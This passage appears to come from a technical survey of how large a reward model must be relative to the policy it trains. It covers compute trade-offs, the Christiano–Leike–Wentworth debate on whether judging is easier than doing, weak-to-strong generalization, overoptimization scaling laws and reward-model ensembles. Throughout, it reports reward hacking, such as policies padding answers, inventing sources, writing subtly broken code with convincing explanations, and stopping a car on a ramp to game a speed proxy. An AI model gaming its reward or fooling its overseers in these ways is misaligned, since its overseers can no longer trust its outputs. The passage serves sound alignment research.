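For example, a developer using GRPO could train an 8B policy with a 72B reward model, or a 16B policy with an 8B reward model. The first option takes 224 billion operations per training token and the second takes 176 billion. Once deployed, the 8B policy takes 16 billion operations per token and the 16B policy takes 32 billion. The second option therefore uses more compute overall once users have received more than three times as many tokens as the policy wrote in training, which would happen quickly with a popular product.

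This only shows which option is cheaper, and the larger policy may well be better. In creative-writing experiments with answer-only judges, Raychev and colleagues got better results from an 8B policy with a 4B judge than from a 4B policy with an 8B judge. The case for a large reward model is strongest when the developer has already fixed the policy's size, for example because the policy has to run on a phone or meet a price target.

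*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a system that uses almost all its training compute to calculate the reward. The researchers trained a small model to suggest concepts that help a larger, frozen model solve problems. To score eight sets of suggestions for one problem, the larger model wrote 1,024 answers and a judge checked each one. After training, running the small model adds less than 0.3% to the compute the larger model needs to write 128 answers.

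Some systems keep the reward model after training, as GopherCite did to choose the best of 64 answers. Even then, the 7B reward model added only 2.5% to the operations that the 280B policy needed to write those answers. Most of the extra computation came from writing 64 answers instead of one.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Money spent on a reward model could instead pay for more training. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied this choice by dividing a fixed number of operations among search (generating responses), learning (updating the policy) and reward (running the reward model). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 policies of 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters on mathematics problems. To reduce the cost, they used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to it.

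A larger policy gets fewer updates from the same budget. In one of the smallest settings, the 1.5B policy got 65 updates and the 7B policy would have got 14.

Wilhelm and Kao trained the 3B policy with several kinds of reward and, for each, looked for the division of compute that produced the highest training reward. With rule-based rewards, such as whether the final answer was correct, the best runs used about 72% of their operations for learning. That share was about 44% with a 7B process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, and about 45% with an imitation of process scoring that needs less compute.

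Wilhelm and Kao warn against concluding that a policy needs less learning when it has a process reward model. The difference in learning's share of compute comes almost entirely from how they count operations. Generating a token with a 3B policy takes about 6 billion operations, and learning from it takes about 15.3 billion with their allowance for LoRA, so learning is 72% of the total. A 7B reward model that reads every token adds 14 billion operations, which lowers that share to 43% even if the policy learns as before. The result for the imitation is harder to explain, unless they included a reward model's operations there too.

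The process reward model used about 40% of the budget, and it is unclear whether the policy benefited. Wilhelm and Kao tested the trained policies on 250 problems from each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. The best policy trained with the process reward model solved 71.4% at the first attempt, compared with 70.8% for the best one trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The difference is three problems out of 500, which is far too small to rank the two methods. When a separate judge rated the quality of the reasoning, a policy trained with a rule that gave partial credit scored highest (0.780, against 0.761 with the process reward model).

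A reward model is also hard to justify in mathematics, because a simple rule can check the answer with almost no compute.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that which training method comes out ahead can depend on whether they are compared at equal updates, tokens or GPU time. In one method, the steps of a solution were scored by having the policy finish it several times from each of five points and measuring how often it reached the correct answer. These extra attempts used 91% of all the tokens generated. After the same number of updates, a 1.5B policy trained this way was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO. But with the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO could make 584 updates instead of 50, and it finished 14.3 points ahead. Its lead was smaller with equal GPU time, at 7.8 points, because generating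 and scoring the extra attempts took less time per token than training on them would have.

These scores came from repeated attempts by the policy, not from a separate reward model, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but the method of comparison does. In NVIDIA's tests for Nemotron-Cascade, a 7B policy did better with a 72B reward model than with a 7B one, but by the estimate above, each training token took about two and a half times as much compute. With the smaller reward model, NVIDIA could have trained for much longer on the same compute budget. That would have helped only if training had stayed stable, which was already difficult with the 7B reward model.

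## Arguments over whether the judge must be as capable as the judged

A small reward model saves money only if the policy doesn't learn to exploit it. Some researchers expect a policy to exploit any judge less capable than itself. Others think judging is so much easier than writing that a weaker judge is good enough. The debate began with people, or imagined AI systems, as the judges, so its arguments are about ability and apply only indirectly to parameter counts.

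### Why a weaker judge might fail

Suppose a user asks for a program that merges two customer databases, and the policy writes 200 lines of code. A judge that can trace the code can reward it for working, but one that can't has to rely on features that accompanied working code in its training data, such as clear variable names, plenty of comments and a confident explanation at the end. Those features are useful as long as the policy's code resembles the code in that data.

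Training changes the code the policy writes, and if adding comments is easier than removing bugs, the policy will learn to add comments. This requires no intent to deceive, because the training algorithm selects whatever behavior earns more reward.

A more capable policy can write more kinds of response that look right but aren't. A weak policy's mistakes tend to be obvious, like a missing bracket, but a strong policy can write code that loses a record only when two customers share a name and a birthday, along with a convincing explanation of why it never loses any. On this argument, the judge has to improve along with the policy and is safe only when it can follow anything the policy can write, which requires the two to be roughly equal in capability.

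That last step is the weakest. A more capable policy also writes more code that works, so it has less need to use tricks to score well. GopherCite's largest policy gave the best answers even though the reward model was the same size for every policy. A judge also doesn't need to follow a whole response to spot one fatal error in it.

A weak judge can also fail without being exploited. If it can't tell a good proof from an excellent one, it gives both the same score, and the policy stops improving but doesn't get worse as it does under overoptimization. Much of the evidence in this debate concerns only one of these two problems.

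### Christiano's smarter overseer

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, considered this problem before anyone used the method on large language models. He assumed the overseer was smarter than the agent it was training and asked whether even that would be enough.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalizes the problem. A strong agent B, whose goals are described by a utility function U, oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an output y and receives the reward B(y), which is B's estimate of U(y). If this estimate is "efficient" relative to A, meaning roughly that A knows nothing that would let it predict B's mistakes, then A can do no better than to aim for what B really wants. But B's estimate may not be efficient even when B is smarter than A.

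Christiano gave the example of an agent that is asked for an original drawing but instead copies an existing picture with a few changes. The agent needs to look at only one picture to make the copy, while the overseer would have to consider every existing picture to rule out copying. The agent has an advantage because its computation contains information about where the drawing came from, and the overseer sees only the drawing.

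Christiano's remedy was to give the overseer that information. The overseer might see which pictures the agent looked at, or the agent might learn to explain its work. Explanations are hard to train, though, because an honest one will sometimes lower the agent's score. He hoped to prevent attacks on the overseer mainly by making it smarter than the agent and giving it some access to the agent's thinking.

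His early writing therefore treats a judge's superior ability as helpful but insufficient. Making a reward model ten times larger than the policy doesn't reveal how the policy arrived at an answer. If the policy cites a plausible but nonexistent book, a large reward model working from memory may not be able to tell whether the book exists, while a much smaller one with access to a library catalogue could check.

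Christiano also proposed a way to create a smarter overseer. A person would break a hard question into smaller ones, have copies of the current agent answer them, and combine the answers. The overseer would then grow stronger as the agent did. But he reasoned that an overseer that needed ten times the resources of the policy could judge fewer than a tenth of its outputs. An ordinary reward model is one way to judge the rest, since it predicts the judgments of people who are too expensive to ask every time. But the policy then trains against the reward model, which again raises the question of how capable the reward model needs to be.

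### Why judging may need less ability

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the best-known case that judging work is easier than doing it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He began with NP, a large class of formal problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. Leike then argued that the pattern extends far beyond formal problems. For example, football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build.

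His most useful example is peer review, because it includes numbers. By his estimate, a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. When two committees considered the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. If each committee had accepted a quarter of papers at random, they would have agreed on 62.5%. The reviews therefore carried some information, but the experiment didn't measure whether the decisions were right.

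Leike himself listed exceptions to the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, buyers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label promises, and the market is full of poor supplements. It is also easier to write your own signature than to decide whether a given signature is genuine.

He also claimed only that people with AI assistance would have an advantage over AI systems that were "similarly smart". Easier judging gives the judge some margin, so a reward model might be able to be somewhat less capable than its policy. The argument doesn't establish how large that margin is, or whether it would cover a ratio of 0.03.

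Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to measure something close to this margin in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They started by asking why reward models help at all. A developer can train a policy directly on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. A reward model trained on the same pairs can't contain any information about people's preferences that the pairs lack. The researchers proved that, under idealised conditions, training directly and training through a reward model produce the same policy.

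In practice, the reward model helped. Swamy and colleagues trained models from Pythia, an open model family, to write summaries. They trained one policy directly on human preference pairs. For another, they drew 25 summaries per prompt, had a reward model rank them, and trained the policy on the highest and lowest. The reward model and both policies started from the same checkpoint and the same human data, and the training algorithm was DPO throughout. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained using the reward model's rankings typically had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher.

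One explanation is that a preference can be a much simpler function than the behaviour that satisfies it. "Short, accurate and covers the main point" is a fairly simple rule, but a policy that follows it has to choose the right word at every step for any text. The reward model learns the simple rule from limited data, and training then only has to search among policies that do well by some simple rule.

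If so, the advantage should vanish when judging is as complex as writing. Two experiments tested this. The first cut the summaries to two words, which made writing about as simple as judging, and the advantage shrank to at most about one point. The second replaced human-style preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular reference summary. A judge can predict that score well only if it has learned the reference summaries, in which case it could also write them. The advantage disappeared in this test. The ROUGE-L result is more convincing because two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve.

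In the experiment most relevant to size, Swamy and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and got nearly the same quality from a reward model much smaller than the policy as from one of equal size. A much larger reward model gave no clear improvement. This is direct evidence that the reward model doesn't need to be as large as the policy, but it covers only summaries and only selection among responses from a policy that isn't training against the reward model. A policy that keeps updating can reach responses that best-of-n would almost never draw.

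### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected that the argument from NP assumes its conclusion, because computer scientists define NP as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. He offered a problem outside NP where checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

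Christiano replied that nobody has to accept every possible program. Someone who asks for a program that stops and gets one whose behaviour is unclear can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. Similarly, a reward model would give a low score to any output it couldn't evaluate. This protects a weak judge, but it can also lead the judge to reject good work. Christiano elsewhere described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. The design may be excellent, but the judge would reject it without finding out. The policy is then limited by the ceiling described earlier.

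Sending work back also relies on the judge noticing its own uncertainty. Wentworth worried about an adversary that looks for cases where the judge is confident but wrong. He added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If the penalty for missing one were death, he argued, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that hardly anyone would then feel competent to write a paper either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to an AI system.

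Whether a judge that misses some flaws is good enough for reinforcement learning depends on which flaws it misses. Suppose an honest response earns 0.6, and a flawed one earns 1 if the judge misses the flaw and 0 if it catches it. A judge that catches half of all flaws at random gives flawed responses an average of 0.5, so training still favours honesty. A second judge might also catch half of all flaws, but catch every arithmetic slip and miss every invented source. Responses with invented sources then average 1, and the policy learns to invent sources. Reward models are closer to the second judge, since they give the same text the same score each time and tend to give similar texts similar scores.

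In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traced much of his wider disagreement with Christiano to this question. He reasoned that if checking is generally easy, then delegating work is viable "in some deep, general sense", but he doubts that checking is generally easy. A developer choosing a reward model only needs to know how easy checking is for the tasks in the training set.

### Tasks with a short check and tasks without one

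Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as an example of a task that is slow to solve and trivial to check. A judge has to confirm that the puzzle's given numbers are unchanged and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. No solver, however capable, can produce a wrong grid that passes. When a complete check is this short, the policy's ability makes no difference to the judge, and a few lines of code can replace the reward model.

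Most short checks are incomplete. Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which anyone can quickly try out. Trying it out shows whether the buttons work, but not whether strangers can read private messages. GopherCite's Red Bull answer was wrong even though it passed its short check, which was whether a quotation supported it.

A response takes longer to check when it is good only if something holds in every case. To show that a program has no security holes, for example, a judge has to consider every input an attacker might try. Leike conceded that responses designed to fool the judge may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. He pointed out that programs that play Go far better than any human have simple weaknesses that opponents can exploit. He also thought that when a judge can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting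 it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw someone had hidden in it.

Checking work takes less time if someone else has already found the flaw. For example, confirming that a particular input crashes a program takes one run. Christiano made this point in reply to Wentworth, and OpenAI had some evidence for it. Leike reported that people helped by a model that wrote critiques found 50% more flaws than people without one, although the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard. A weak judge could therefore supervise a strong policy with the help of a strong critic, but the developer would still have to pay for a capable model. Critics can also make up flaws, so the judge still has to recognise which ones are false. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that nobody really knew yet how well the various proposals for assisted judging worked.

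Developers can also break a long check into short ones with a rubric, a list of separate criteria such as "states the correct unit". *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges that applied rubrics to science questions in otherwise identical training. One was an 8B model that wrote out its verdicts. The other was a 1.7B model with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal representations instead of its written output.

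| Judge | Time spent judging | Final policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, written verdicts | 25.0 hours | 0.594 |
| 1.7B with a probe | 2.3 hours | 0.643 |

The smaller judge, with 1.7B parameters, produced the better policy and took less than a tenth of the judging time. The researchers had trained its probe on 500 responses labelled by GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43. GPT-4o also scored the final policies, so the probe may have done well partly by learning how GPT-4o scores responses. Even so, if the policy had only exploited flaws in the 1.7B judge, there would be no obvious reason for it to score well with GPT-4o.

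### Average accuracy and the worst response a search can find

Test-set accuracy measures how well a reward model judges typical responses, but training selects for responses with exceptionally high scores. Suppose a judge is right about 999 responses in every 1,000 and gives the remaining bad one the highest score. This error would barely lower its test accuracy. The chance that at least one such response appears among n is 1 − 0.999^n, so best-of-16 sampling would pick a bad response only 1.6% of the time, but best-of-1,000 would pick one 63% of the time.

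In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty controls how strongly the policy optimizes for the judge's score. In theory, the optimal policy under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(score/β), where β is the penalty coefficient. If the judge scores the bad response 0.5 too high and all other responses equally, the share of bad responses under the optimal policy depends heavily on β.

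| Penalty coefficient | Share of bad responses before training | Share in the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 13% |
| 0.04 | 0.1% | 99.6% |

Limiting optimization can keep a weak judge useful. The same judge can be nearly harmless at a KL coefficient of 0.2 and disastrous at 0.04. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04, but real training runs usually stop well before they reach the ideal policy.

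Exploitation depends on how often the policy can produce a response the judge overrates, how much the judge overrates it, and how strongly training optimizes for the judge's score. A more capable judge should overrate fewer responses, and by less, while a more capable policy may produce convincing errors more often. If the starting policy would write a certain deceptive response once in a billion attempts, InstructGPT's 256,000 training responses would almost certainly not have included it, unless earlier updates had made it more likely. None of these factors has to change abruptly when the judge and policy are the same size. The jump from 13% to 99.6% also shows that a run can collapse suddenly without crossing any size threshold, so a collapse with a small reward model isn't by itself evidence that the reward model must be as large as the policy.

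The developer can also update the reward model during training by asking people to compare the policy's latest responses and retraining it on their choices. If the policy has begun to pad its answers, padded answers now appear among the rejected ones. The judge then has to be reliable only near the policy's current behaviour and only until the next round, though new labels can't fix an error that the labelers share. Leike noted that InstructGPT's training run was so short that people could have rated every response by hand. He accepted that a proxy is useful only for a while, and he expected human labels to reach a limit too: "At some point our models will learn to fool our human evaluators".

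Experiments have also found that a judge with higher average accuracy can train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned before answering with judges that answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories but trained worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. In some cases, an early checkpoint of a reasoning judge also trained a better policy than a later, more accurate one. These results depend on an evaluator that was itself a trained model, and a smaller follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

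### Weak-to-strong generalization

The people who label data for reward models may one day be less capable than the models they are training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied an analogous case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a weak model in place of the people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those imperfect labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

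The large model could simply have copied its supervisor's mistakes. To see how far it did better, the researchers calculated the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 75% and the student scores 61.5%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap.

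On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Adding a loss term that encouraged the student to trust its own confident predictions raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. When the task was to predict human preferences between ChatGPT responses, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

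The preference result suggests that poor labels can cancel most of the benefit of a larger reward model. In these experiments, a large reward model trained on a weak labeler's labels improved only about a tenth as much as it would have with correct labels. Developers therefore need to increase model size and label quality together, at least with ordinary fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues also saw something that resembles overoptimization. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell, even before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap on the preference task, but finding that point required the true labels. However, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, though one might expect a more capable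 learner to copy more.

These experiments are better evidence about the ceiling than about exploitation, because the researchers measured the reward model's accuracy but did not train a policy with it. A student that learns from labels encounters the supervisor's errors only as often as they occur in those labels, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a policy for finding more of them. Even if a strong student has trouble imitating its supervisor's errors, a strong policy may still exploit them easily.

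Later theory reached similar conclusions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor needs to generalize well and be well calibrated, so that when it is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. Training also needs to stop before the student fits the supervisor's mistakes. For a related setting, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the supervisor's error were 0.30 and the disagreement 0.08, the student's error would be at most 0.22. Without those assumptions, the disagreement could come from new mistakes by the student.

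### What each view predicts

The views differ most clearly on what should happen when a developer changes the size of only one model. Testing this requires a gold reward as well as the reward model's own scores.

| View | Same policy, larger reward models | Same reward model, larger policies |
|---|---|---|
| Parity is a threshold | Results improve sharply up to the policy's size, then level off | Results break down once the policy is larger |
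| Larger policies exploit faster | Results improve, with no special point at equal size | Quality peaks earlier in training or falls further afterwards |
| Smooth change, no threshold | Results improve gradually and depend mainly on the reward model | Larger policies give better results, with no earlier peak |

The existing results don't fit the threshold view well. Swamy and colleagues saw no sudden change in summarization when the reward model became smaller than the policy. Raychev and colleagues found substantial benefits from larger judges in creative writing, including judges larger than the policy, where a strict threshold would predict little further gain. NVIDIA's remark that larger policies increasingly exploited its reward models is consistent with both a threshold and the view that larger policies exploit faster.

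Testing reward models of different sizes on a single policy size can mislead. If a 7B policy does badly with reward models below 7B, the cause may be the ratio, or it may be that models below 7B can't judge the task. Repeating the test with a 70B policy would help separate these explanations. The ratio would matter if the threshold moved to 70B, and the reward model's own ability would matter if it stayed at 7B. The reward models would also have to come from one family and share their training data. Otherwise, a real threshold in ability could appear at almost any parameter ratio, because an 8B reward model from one family can outperform a 70B one from another.

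## Simulations in which the true reward is known

To find out when a policy starts exploiting its reward model, researchers need to measure the true quality of its responses throughout training. Asking people to rate them is expensive, because the changes in quality are often small and tracking them takes many measurements. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They could then score as many responses as they liked, and change the size of either the policy or the reward model training it while keeping the other fixed.

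### A reward model in place of the labelers

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6B reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3M to 3B parameters. They then optimized a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They switched off the KL penalty in most runs, so the policy could move far from its starting point. They scaled the gold scores so that 0 is the starting policy's average and 1 is one standard deviation higher.

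One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The paper lists the answers to it that a 12M proxy picked as the pool of candidates grew.

| Responses drawn | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
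| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as the pool grows. The gold score jumps around for a single prompt, but follows a smooth curve when averaged over many. In the last row, the gold model scored "a pothole" above the correct answer, which shows a weakness of the design. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it cannot detect the gold model's own errors about what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

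### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the gold reward for each method. Both use d, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and two coefficients, a and b:

Best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a represents how much the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and b represents how quickly the gains erode. The reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the reward there is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and the reward there is b·exp(a/b − 1).

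The coefficients in this table are invented, to show how the formulas behave.

| Method | a | b | KL distance at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.16 | 6.3 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.125 | 10.2 | 1.28 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.20 | 55 | 1.48 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.18 | 106 | 1.86 |

In the first row, the reward peaks at d = 0.8/0.32 = 2.5, a KL distance of 6.25, where it is 2.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 1. Reaching that distance takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. With the better reward model in the second row, the peak is 28% higher but takes about 76,000 responses. A developer who stopped at the best of 64 would get 0.92 with the first reward model and 1.03 with the second. The difference between reward models is therefore much smaller under light optimization, which may partly explain why Swamy and colleagues saw so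 little benefit from larger ones under best-of-n.

In the reinforcement learning rows, cutting b by a tenth raises the peak by about a quarter and almost doubles the KL distance at which it occurs. But KL distances aren't comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL distance both to improve a policy and to make it worse. The methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

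The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000 responses (about 10 nats). They found the reinforcement learning formula by trying several forms. It can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, later reproduced the general pattern with open models, using a 1.4B policy and a 7B gold model. Larger proxies and more data again gave better gold scores. They had to mislabel a quarter of the training pairs to see overoptimization clearly under best-of-n, because they could generate only 12,500 responses per prompt.

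### What changes as the reward model grows

In Gao's experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted every proxy size, so all of the improvement came from the decrease in b.

Each equal reduction in b raises the peak by more than the last. With an invented value of a = 0.6, lowering b from 0.22 to 0.20 raises the peak from 1.24 to 1.48, and lowering b to 0.18 raises the peak to 1.86. Reductions of this size can't continue indefinitely, because b would eventually reach zero and the proxy would never fail.

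The proxies ranged from 0.0025 to 2.5 times the size of the policy, and Gao and colleagues report no break in the trend where the sizes match. If a reward model had to be as large as its policy, b should have dropped sharply near 1.2B and then levelled off. The evidence is much better below that size than above it, and the experiment provides little evidence about ratios like the 8 or 10 that NVIDIA and Google have used.

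A larger reward model did not make up for a lack of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Above about 2,000 comparisons, larger proxies generally improved faster as data was added.

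Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied the effect of data more closely, with newer models, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). They used a 70B gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses from a 4B policy, then trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on those pairs. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses. This peak grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labelled pairs at all three proxy sizes, including the one that matched the policy.

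That is very slow growth. If the formula holds, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 produces half the gain available between 600 and 300,000, and the other half takes the remaining 290,000. The formula's exact form is less certain than the slow growth, because a plain logarithm fitted the 0.6B proxy almost equally well.

Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the gain in gold reward:

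gain ≤ σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, K is the KL distance the policy may move, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit. The policy needs both room to move and enough data to tell which responses are good, so increasing only one of these eventually stops helping.

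This limit holds however a developer uses the comparisons, and it doesn't depend on the size of the reward model. But the proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so learning that one response is good reveals nothing about any other. The theorem therefore leaves out the main advantage of a larger pretrained reward model, which is that it can generalize better from the responses in its training data to similar ones.

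### Why the gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues interpret their two coefficients using a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the simplest kind, called regressional, the proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise. Picking the response with the highest proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected gain in gold reward is the gain in proxy reward multiplied by

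Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold reward, the fraction is 0.8. A response that the proxy scores 2 points above average then has a gold reward 1.6 points above average, on average. The gain is smaller than the proxy score suggests, but a higher proxy score still means a better response on average, so noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall.

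The fall needs another explanation, and Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, where the policy moves to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. They associate a with the loss from noise and b with failures on unfamiliar responses. On this reading, a larger reward model helps mainly by staying reliable further from its training data, which fits NVIDIA's later finding that larger reward models were more robust to changes in the policy.

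This interpretation is plausible, but it is inferred from the shape of the curves rather than from the responses themselves. Gao and colleagues also think their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They warn that their formulas may stop working for models capable of this.

### Larger policies against the same reward model

Changing the policy's size tests more directly whether a strong policy exploits a weak reward model. Gao and colleagues optimized 1.2B and 6B policies against the same 12M proxy reward model. The 6B policy, 500 times the size of the reward model, started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, so the 6B policy did not exploit the proxy more.

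Results were similar with a 3B proxy. This repetition is useful because the proxy is 2.5 times the size of the 1.2B policy but half the size of the 6B one. If a proxy had to be at least as large as its policy, the 6B policy would have failed much sooner.

Gao and colleagues expected larger policies to overoptimize faster, but they didn't. The 6B policy even moved a shorter KL distance than the smaller one in the same number of training steps. They suggest this may be because reinforcement learning uses the scores to reweight the responses a policy would already write. A larger policy starts with better responses, but the reweighting works the same way.

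However, the test compared only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, so a slow trend towards faster exploitation could easily go unnoticed. There could also be a sudden change at some larger size, which the researchers suggest looking for.

More recent results are mixed. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies did better with a fixed answer-only judge. With a fixed thinking judge, however, an 8B policy peaked earlier than a 4B policy, at around step 130 compared with around step 320.

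### Policies that find a loophole only when they are large enough

Larger policies sometimes did much worse in experiments with hand-written rewards. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards that each differed from the true goal, then trained policies whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

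In the traffic task, the true goal was to keep the average journey short, but one proxy rewarded high average speed. Small policies learned to merge a car onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger policies learned to stop the car on the ramp indefinitely. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway kept moving fast, but it left the passengers in the stopped car waiting.

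For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as policies grew. In four of those cases the fall was abrupt, with a change in behaviour at a particular size, as in the traffic example. Policies just below that size would have shown little sign of the change. The researchers tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller policy, but each detector did poorly on at least one task.

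A flawed reward did not always lead to exploitation. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the player for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earned points. (Some policies did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.)

Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even for policies that had learned to exploit the proxy. A reward model that usually agrees with people could likewise be exploited.

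These results seem to conflict with Gao's, but differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. A hand-written reward has a definite loophole, and a policy needs some skill to find it. Stopping a car on a ramp at the right moment takes more skill than padding an answer, which even a small language model can do. If padding is the easiest way to exploit a learned reward model, policy size may make little difference until the policy is capable of harder exploits, such as writing a convincing but false proof.

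Pan and colleagues also covered a far wider range of sizes. Their smallest networks had only a few units, so adding more often made them able to do the task at all, whereas Gao's 1.2B policy could already write fluent text. Finally, Pan and colleagues always made the value network the same size as the policy, so they can't separate the two effects.

Pan and colleagues show that larger policies can exploit a fixed reward more, and that exploitation sometimes increases suddenly as policies grow. Their rewards were hand-written formulas, which have no size comparable to a policy's, so they don't show that exploitation begins when the policy becomes larger than its reward model.

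### One large reward model or several small ones

A developer can also use extra parameters for an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same response. If one model happens to score a response too high, the others may not. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

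The next table uses invented scores to show how these rules differ. The penalty is half the variance, the setting that worked best in the best-of-n experiments.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| Fools one model | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.9 | 1.08 |

With the mean, the response that fools one model wins. With either of the cautious rules, the sound response wins.

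The experiments gave the same ordering in most cases. With 44M-parameter reward models and a quarter of the labels wrong, the ensembles raised the final gold reward under best-of-n by up to about 75% over the average single model. The policy still overoptimized against the ensemble's mean reward, but not against the cautious rules.

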